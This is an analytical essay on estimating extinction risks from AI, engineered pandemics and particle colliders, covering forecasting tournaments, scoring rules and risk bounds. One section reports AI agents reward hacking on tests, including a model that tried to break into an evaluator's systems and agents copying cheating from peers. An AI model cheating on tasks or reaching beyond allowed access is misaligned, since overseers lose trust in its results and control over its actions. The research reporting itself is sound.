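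Nobody tried the second format on the tournament's superforecasters or experts. Many of the experts had thought about AI risk for years, and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities, so both groups should be harder to sway. But a much smaller effect would still matter. A tenfold drop would take the experts' median from 3% to 0.3%, below the superforecasters' median in the original format.

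After the XPT forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its five research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Its 2025 review of the tournament's accuracy still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

### Checking the short-run forecasts

The tournament had 172 questions, many about the near future so that the forecasts could be checked. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows that participants underestimated AI progress. The figures below are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

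| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An outcome with a 9% probability will sometimes happen, so no single row proves that anyone made a mistake. But all four rows show the same pattern, which suggests that most participants expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The four outcomes aren't independent, because one burst of general progress could have produced them all. Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did.

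The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects, so they may not have also been closer to the truth about extinction. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all the questions in their fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups easily beat the educated public, but individual participants didn't beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

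The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each person's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried about AI. The test wasn't very demanding, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Forecasters could do well on such questions by predicting little change, even without much insight. Better evidence may come in 2030, when more of the questions will have answers.

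The surprises about AI progress affect only one part of the risk estimates, the chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. Forecasting closed at the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 38% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives by 2100 and a 1% chance that it then kills everyone. If the superforecaster became certain of its arrival, the estimate would rise to 1%, a third of the experts' median. A larger increase would require evidence about what such AI would do, which scores on mathematics problems don't provide.

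The accuracy check also showed that the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts helps because people's separate mistakes partly cancel, but it doesn't remove a mistake that most people share, such as the one they made in forecasting AI progress.

### Why a good record reveals little about small probabilities

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that, for rare events, we can't decide which forecaster to trust by comparing their records on other questions.

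They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%. The second forecaster would therefore report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions.

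A common way to score them is the *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events with true probabilities below 1%. On those events, the perfect forecaster's expected score is better by on the order of 0.01. Averaged over all events, the advantage is therefore around 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

Luck affects the scores far more than that. A single score has a variance of about 0.1, so after N forecasts the average score typically strays from its expected value by about

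√(0.1 / N)

With 10,000 forecasts this is about 0.003, or about 30 times the advantage the test is supposed to detect. About a hundred million forecasts would reduce it to 0.00003, well below the advantage of 0.0001. With the *Brier score*, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the test would need about a trillion forecasts.

These numbers are large partly because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on every event with a probability above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, the comparison would then need about 100,000 questions instead of a hundred million. If all the questions were about events with true probabilities below 1%, around a thousand would be enough. That is more realistic, but the tournament had only 172 questions, and no one has a thousand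 settled questions that resemble extinction from AI.

The logarithmic score also heavily penalizes forecasters who give a very low probability to something that then happens, and the penalty is infinite if they gave it zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who are unsure therefore do best to report a number near the top of their range, which would push published estimates up.

A forecaster who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%. That is 5,000 times the lower figure, but it correctly combines the two possibilities. The forecaster has a reason to report more than the average only if they care more about avoiding a huge penalty than about their expected score. So a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting their true average can produce high estimates without any bias. From the published number alone,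 a reader can't tell whether a forecaster firmly believes the risk is 0.5% or is torn between two very different views.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety work or forecasting. They accept that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those reasons aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. That is an argument about who should have to prove their case, and it doesn't make the true risk lower.

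### Does agreement among language models count?

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question that researchers were asked in 2023. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large.

The models' agreement on roughly 10% is less impressive than it would be from 241 people who had worked on the question separately, because developers train language models on overlapping collections of text. These probably include published surveys of AI researchers and may include Ord's book, in which he also estimates the risk from AI at 1 in 10. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people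 have written, shaped by later training.

A standard formula shows how much shared sources reduce the value of agreement. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, averaging them is only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. For 241 models and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten. For a correlation of 0.5, it comes to two. Nobody knows the real correlation, because nobody knows the true risk from which to measure the errors. The formula also assumes that the estimates are right on average, and if the text that the models learned from is misleading, adding more models won't help.

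Some of the results are harder to explain as models repeating published numbers. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, and more expensive models are usually more capable. Making models reason for longer barely changed their main estimates but raised the upper end of the ranges they gave. More capable models may have better information about what AI can do, they may have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, or their developers may have trained them differently. Kauk proposes checking whether the answers stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does this, the models' agreement adds very little to the evidence from human surveys.

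### What measurements of behaviour can settle

Researchers can measure how often AI systems behave in certain ways, and others can check those frequencies. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. For this test, the tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models it reported on in mid-November, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

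Britain's AI Security Institute has measured something similar in tests of hacking ability. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat. When a setup error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The institute used another AI model to spot the cheating and treats the measured rates as lower limits, because some attempts probably went unnoticed.

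These results bear on the middle of Carlsmith's argument. They are good evidence that ordinary training does not reliably make AI systems keep to their users' rules. The large differences between models also suggest that developers can reduce cheating. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal. But without a trend, we can't extrapolate from these results to the far more capable systems that people worry about.

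How often AI agents cheat also depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When agents saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% of them cheated too. A model that rarely cheats when it works alone could therefore cheat much more often in a team.

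If a model never cheated in 1,000 independent runs, the method behind the survival bound would give an upper limit of about 1 in 430 on its chance of cheating in each run, using a relative likelihood of 0.1. That limit would apply only to that model and those tasks. The record of human survival grows by a year every year, but developers replace their models every few months and must start a new count for each one.

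A limit on cheating also does not give a limit on extinction risk. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a news article about the tracker, makes the usual connection between the two in its title. The connection is reasonable as a warning, but turning it into a probability would require knowing how often systems that cheat on small tasks go on to seek power over people, whether they could get it, and whether anyone would stop them in time. Current tests don't measure those things at the scale of a global catastrophe, so the numbers still have to come from judgement.

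Measurements could still bring the two sides' estimates closer if each side predicted the results beforehand. Suppose people who put the risk at 3% had predicted that cheating would persist as models improved, while people who put it at 0.38% had predicted that it would disappear. Results showing that cheating persisted would then favour the first group's estimate. If both groups had expected cheating at roughly the present rates, the same results would give neither a reason to change its estimate.

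## How engineered-pandemic risk is estimated from partial data

There is more data for estimating the risk from engineered pandemics than the risk from AI, but less than for natural hazards. Epidemics have killed people throughout history, laboratories have had accidents, and governments and private groups have used biological weapons. None of these events came close to ending humanity, so anyone estimating extinction risk can start from these data but has to extrapolate far beyond them.

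*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) collects much of the historical record of deadly disease. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people, and the Black Death killed over a quarter of Europeans. Some smaller populations fared even worse, including the Western Abenaki of North America, who lost 98% of their people after Europeans brought new diseases. Disease has also wiped out at least one species of mammal, a rat on Christmas Island.

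Deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 were deadly, killing five people. States used, or may have used, biological weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000. The worst case was an outbreak in China that killed an estimated 30,000 people after Japanese attacks. Eighteen cases in 85 years is about one every five years, but most came before the treaty banning such weapons, and many during wars between great powers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore halved the rate, to about a 10% chance per year.

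### From past events to extinction

They then estimated the risk of extinction in several ways, the simplest of which used an informal survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Nobody had trained or tested the participants in giving probabilities, and people who choose to attend such a conference may be unusually worried.

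A second approach starts from laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents in American research had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. That gives 0.016% to 0.8% per year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

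The remaining approach uses a *power law*, a pattern in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, earlier research put that factor at about three. The share of attacks that kill more than x people is then x^−0.5, and for 5 billion people this is

(5,000,000,000)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 1 in 10 chance that a disaster of this size would lead to extinction. They did a similar calculation for war, using 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 and an exponent of −0.41, and also assumed that biological weapons would cause the deaths in one in ten of the largest wars.

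| Starting point | Step to extinction | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | None, as participants estimated extinction directly | 1 in 50 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 10,000 pandemics | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Terrorism | 1 in 10 attacks with over 5 billion deaths | About 1 in 7,000 |
| War | 1 in 10 biological wars with over 5 billion deaths | 1 in 20,000 |

The survey result is 12,500 times the lowest laboratory result. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that 1 in 10,000 pandemics would be an existential catastrophe. The top of the laboratory range implies 0.8 pandemics per century, so the risk would match the survey's 2% if one in 40 were an existential catastrophe. The bottom of the range implies only 0.016 pandemics per century, so even if every one ended humanity, the risk would be 1.6%, still below the survey's figure.

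Even if every attack with over 5 billion deaths led to extinction, the terrorism calculation would give a risk of only 0.14% per century, which is also well below the survey's 2%. Anyone who accepts the survey's figure has to expect accidents or attacks to become much more common or much deadlier than they have been. That may well happen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think the main source of future risk is technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons, and they acknowledge that their calculations leave it out.

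The power law is also a fragile basis for an estimate. One of the largest attacks of this kind, by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had over 1,000 casualties, most of them injuries, and the formula extrapolates from there to 5 billion deaths. Changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the estimate about ninefold. The formula also applies only to attacks with at least one victim, but the assumed rate of one attack a year includes hoaxes. Counting only the 1 in 42 bioterrorism incidents that killed anyone would lower the estimate to about 1 in 300,000 per century.

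Such low results are less reassuring than they look because, as with a possible flaw in the survival argument, a small chance that the risk is much higher can account for most of the overall estimate. Someone who gives the survey's 2% a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts the lowest laboratory result, should estimate the risk at about 1 in 5,000 per century, which is higher than any of the calculated results in the table.

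### Ord's 1 in 30

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the century is somewhat higher than the survey's and about 240 times the terrorism result. Ord counts unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but this can't explain the whole difference, because the 1 in 10,000 figure in the laboratory approach also allows for permanent collapse.

Ord worries partly because biotechnology is spreading. In a podcast interview, Ord argued that as more people gain access to it, the chance grows that one of them will have the very rare wish to kill everyone. The philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's estimate too high and quotes this passage at the start of a critique, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023).

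Ord's argument is a good reason to expect more attempts, but it provides little basis for estimating how many would succeed or how often a successful one would kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list some of the obstacles. A disease would have to reach remote populations, kill people with rare genetic resistance and outpace efforts to detect and treat it. An estimate of 1 in 30 requires a judgment about how likely all that is, which can't be derived from the growing number of people with access to biotechnology.

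Thorstad also says that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's claim. Some readers replied that his evidence for this came from a few papers and a small panel, and that biorisk experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction alone. But the tournament's experts weren't representative either.

### The tournament's estimates

In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports median forecasts up to 2100 for events of three sizes. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

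| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

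The organisers worried that discussing the two larger event sizes could spread dangerous information, so they left those questions out of the main tournament and asked them in separate surveys, where participants gave forecasts without written reasons. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, compared with 73 superforecasters. With seven answers, the median is the fourth highest, so the 1% for extinction could have been quite different if one or two other people had taken part. The organisers had also recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, and they think these experts probably worry about it more than biosecurity specialists in general.

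Experts and superforecasters disagree more about engineered pathogens as the events get larger. The experts' estimate is about 2.6 times the superforecasters' for an event that kills 1% of people, nearly four times for a catastrophe and 100 times for extinction. They therefore disagree mostly about how often a catastrophe would kill almost everyone. Dividing each group's median estimate for extinction by its median for a catastrophe gives only a rough idea of what the group thinks, but it suggests that superforecasters expect about one in 80 engineered catastrophes to end in extinction, while experts expect one in three.

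Superforecasters thought a natural pathogen slightly more likely than an engineered one to cause a catastrophe, but they put the probability of extinction more than five times higher for an engineered pathogen. These views are reasonable together. Natural epidemics have killed a large share of humanity before, but evolution doesn't select for diseases that kill everyone, while a person might design one that does.

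Historical data were most useful for forecasting the smallest events. Most teams put the historical rate of natural pathogens killing over 1% of humanity within five years at roughly 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would imply a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median forecast was about a sixth of that. Many participants expected vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance to keep lowering the risk, though they disagreed about which centuries to count in the historical rate. For most questions about biological weapons, the historical rate was zero.

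The experts' answers on those questions are hard to reconcile with their extinction estimate. Their median forecast was that no biological weapon would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, while superforecasters expected about 0.19 such events. Yet the experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability 100 times as high as the superforecasters did. They may have expected the danger to come after 2050, or from something the questions didn't cover, and Williams suggests an AI releasing a pathogen as an example. Participants also may not have connected their estimates of the overall risk with their estimates of the ways it could happen.

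Between the tournament's first and last surveys, superforecasters lowered their estimates of extinction risk from engineered pathogens about tenfold, while the experts raised theirs slightly. The same pattern held among people who answered both surveys, so it didn't come from the more worried superforecasters dropping out.

Both groups thought biological risk was less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, while Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times that from nuclear war. Estimates also differ widely on how engineered pandemics compare with natural risk. A post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the superforecasters' median for extinction from non-human causes as 0.0043% by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate for engineered pathogens is a little over twice that, while Ord's is about 330 times his total for natural risk.

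### Forecasting what AI adds

Researchers have more recently studied how much AI could increase the risk of epidemics. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts this problem with cybersecurity, where experts can draw on decades of recorded incidents. There is no similar database of biological attacks, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025, describes the largest study of this kind at the time. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if AI had particular abilities. The median expert answers were:

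| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a difficult virology task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Applying the study's numbers directly would raise the risk estimate to 1.5%. This assumes that doing well on the test means an AI can help people do the work in a laboratory.

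A trial by the nonprofit Active Site tested more directly whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models. Only about nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI. It also used models from the summer of 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

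Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters had made median predictions of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. The forecasters also gave a median chance of 0.3% that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range for an event far smaller than extinction.

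Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after the trial, 26 lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, which hardly happened during four months of argument about AI extinction risk. The shared experimental result probably helped, but the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, which could have had the same effect.

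Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about a future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose only to 0.7%, presumably because they thought would-be attackers lack other things besides laboratory skill.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to convert AI test results into an estimate of attack risk. In its main scenario, AI gives many more science graduates the necessary skills, and the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An epidemic of that size would kill only about one in 6,000 of the people now alive.

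### How far smaller epidemics limit the estimate

A pandemic that killed everyone would also be an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so it can't be more likely than an epidemic of that size. If the forecast of 0.3% a year held for a century, the chance of at least one such human-caused epidemic would be about 26%. This is a very high upper bound on the risk of extinction from human-caused epidemics over that century.

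An extinction estimate also depends on what share of these epidemics would end humanity. A rate of 0.3% a year implies an expected 0.3 epidemics per century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 would require about one in nine of them to be an existential catastrophe. The biorisk experts' 1% would require one in 30 to cause extinction, and the superforecasters' 0.01% would require one in 3,000. If AI raised the yearly rate to 1.5%, each of these shares would be a fifth as large, but Ord's would still be about 330 times the superforecasters'.

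No biological weapon is suspected of having killed more than 100,000 people since 1915. Applying the method behind the survival bound to those roughly 110 years, with a relative likelihood of 0.1, gives an upper limit of about 2% on the yearly probability of such an event. This limit excludes laboratory accidents and assumes that the danger hasn't grown, which people worried about new technology dispute.

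Estimates of the share of engineered pandemics that would end humanity can draw only on distant comparisons, such as the Western Abenaki. About 2% of them survived even though the diseases were new to them and they had no modern medicine. A pandemic would have to be deadlier than that almost everywhere to cause extinction directly, although a less deadly one might do so by bringing down the societies that survivors depend on. The likelihood of either outcome depends on future weapons and defences, so people have to judge it without a record to draw on.

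## Whether the two numbers are commensurable

The case against comparing natural and technological risk can be set out as a short argument:

1. Data constrain the figure for natural risk.
2. No data constrain the figure for technological risk.
3. Numbers with such different support do not belong on one scale.
4. So it is a mistake to compare them.

Critics who call the two figures incommensurable could mean that they are different kinds of quantity, like a weight and a length. If frequencies and credences differ in that way, neither risk can be called larger, and the ratio between them has no meaning. The critics could also mean that the figures are the same kind of quantity but rest on unequal evidence, since one is measured and the other is a judgment. In that case it makes sense to ask which risk is larger, and the answer may even be obvious, but the ratio could be badly wrong.

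### Past cases, theory and judgement

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor made the strongest recent case that nothing constrains the estimates for AI. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to use past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a *reference class*. The choice of class changes the estimate, perhaps by 20% in this example, but insurers can tolerate that. Another way is to work the probability out from a theory. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes calculates that he has exactly a two in three chance of catching a suspect, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. The remaining way is to rely on the forecaster's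 own judgement.

For asteroids, scientists can combine past cases with theory because the system is purely physical. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones happen without having seen any. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

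People have tried both methods for AI. For past cases, they have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For theory, some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and it has no bearing on whether people would stay in control. The only remaining method is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

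They are right about the central question, since no past case resembles losing control of a more capable AI. But they accept that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives the example of Greece leaving the euro, which looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. An AI catastrophe would resemble past cases less than a Greek exit would have, but the difference is still one of degree.

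The last step in the asteroid estimate is also a judgement, because nobody has seen how modern people would cope after a giant impact. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can use a model to calculate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for this possibility is partly guessing. They are writing about AI forecasts, but the point applies equally to the survival bound, where a 1% chance of a flaw could double Ord's total for natural risk.

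### A technological risk with a natural record

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), built to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. One worry was *vacuum decay*, in which a violent collision shifts empty space into a different state that then spreads at the speed of light. Another was that the collider might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the usual kinds. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could absorb ordinary nuclei and grow until it had consumed the planet.

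Nobody had run such a machine before. But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding at similar energies for billions of years. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, used those collisions to limit the risk. They cite an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. They expected RHIC to make about 2 × 10^11 in ten years. The upper limit on its chance of causing vacuum decay is therefore about

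(2 × 10^11) / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

This is the same reasoning as the survival bound, with collisions in place of years.

Strangelets are harder to rule out this way. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon a vast number of times without destroying it, but a strangelet made in such an impact would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. A head-on collision in a collider could leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars, and a star that contained one would eventually explode much like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae every thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could cause at most half of them, which limits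 the chance of a dangerous strangelet to 10^−19 per collision. At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, the annual risk is at most 2 × 10^−9.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) compared the limits on strangelet risk that the two groups had published. The table adds the limit for vacuum decay.

| Danger | Evidence | Upper limit over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | Cosmic-ray collisions across the universe | 1 in 5 × 10^35 |
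| Strangelets, least cautious assumptions | Survival of the Moon | 1 in 50 billion |
| Strangelets, most cautious assumptions | Survival of the Moon | 1 in 100,000 |
| Strangelets that destroy the Earth quickly | Rate of supernovae | 1 in 50 million |
| Strangelets that destroy it over a billion years | Rate of supernovae | 1 in 500,000 |

Kent, a Cambridge physicist, thought physicists found these limits far too reassuring. With six billion people alive at the time, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance amounts to 60,000. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. In an early version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase they removed after Kent objected.

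In a 2015 note, Kent guessed how they had come to write this. On their original, most cautious figures, if RHIC had been almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e^−10,000, or practically zero. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and its chance of surviving would be 37%. The Moon's existence is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one. The lunar limits in the table use the same 37% standard. Under the stricter 10% standard that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for human survival, the limit of 1 in 100,000 would loosen to about 1 in 43,000.

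Kent also stressed that these were bounds, not estimates. The true risk could be zero, and physicists had good theoretical reasons to think it was. Each bound also depended on assumptions about how strangelets form, move and decay, and neither group said how confident it was in them. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that sufficiently odd assumptions would make the bounds useless, so they relied mainly on theory. For example, the Moon's survival would give no limit if only gold nuclei at RHIC's energies could produce strangelets and the strangelets were always produced at rest. Ord and colleagues later counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere is 0.3%, which is more than a million times the annual risk that the argument allows.

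Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the bounds by using the Earth's late formation in the history of the universe to limit natural planet-destroying catastrophes to one per billion years. They combined this limit with Jaffe and colleagues' work to put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year. Kent, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, replied that if catastrophes strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting a given time is the same whenever it formed, so the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's late formation. Kent added that the second step treats colliders as at least 1,000 times safer than nature, while the most cautious assumptions support a factor of only ten.

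Data therefore did constrain a technological risk, though applying them took a good deal of judgement. In another case, physicists had strong theory but no probability. During the Second World War, scientists at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and found convincing physical reasons why it could not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no such calculation. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

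Natural and technological risks therefore don't line up neatly with measured and guessed ones:

| | Mostly data and theory | Mostly judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Extinction from an asteroid | Permanent collapse after a supervolcanic eruption |
| Technological | Vacuum decay in a collider | Extinction caused by AI |

Data could constrain the risk from colliders because the same process had already occurred in nature many more times than people planned to run it. Many diseases have also occurred naturally, but none were designed to kill everyone, and nothing like advanced AI has occurred in nature. The claim that no data constrain technological risk is therefore wrong as a general rule, too strong for engineered pandemics, and close to true for AI, which makes up about half of Ord's total for human-made risk.

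### Measuring belief by choices

One argument for putting such different numbers on one scale is that a person's degree of belief, or credence, in any uncertain event can be measured from the choices they would make, as Frank Ramsey (1926) and Leonard Savage (1954) showed. Someone who would pay at most £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 0.3 in rain. The prices must also be consistent, because someone who would pay £60 for this ticket and £60 for one that pays £100 if it stays dry would spend £120 to get £100.

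A choice between safeguards can measure a person's credence in human extinction just as well as a bet could if anyone were able to collect on it. Suppose a machine has a known 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone this century, and a person can either switch it off or remove all natural extinction risk for the same period. If they have no preference, their credence in natural extinction is about 1 in 10,000. Asking the same question about AI, and adjusting the machine's odds until they again have no preference, gives their credence in extinction from AI in the same unit.

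The survival record alone does not give a probability of natural extinction, so anyone who wants to act on it has to add a prior, which makes the natural figure a credence, like the estimate for AI. A critic who accepts only frequencies would have to reject both figures, because there is no series of human extinctions to count.

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* suggests treating Ord's figures only as a ranking, but ranking the risks still requires at least a rough common scale.

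The collider debate included a direct comparison of this kind. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and with some allowance for survivors, the extinction risk is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which a collider is acceptable if its risk is below about 1 in a billion per year. The main limit from Dar and colleagues, 2 in a billion, is slightly too weak to pass. Kent leaned towards rejecting the test, because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. His objection is to what people wanted to infer from the comparison, and it assumes that the two risks can be compared.

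Consistent prices don't make a credence accurate, though. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in a billion can both avoid a guaranteed loss. People's choices may also depend on how the question is asked, as the public's estimates for AI did when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and added examples. The two formats produced different probabilities, which can't both have been a good guide to what the public believed.

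### How much a difference of degree matters

The philosopher Huw Price defends the use of expert estimates for AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) considers the objection that engineers have objective, evidence-based probabilities while people who worry about AI do not, and replies that the difference is "one of degree". His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Neither group had large statistical trials to draw on.

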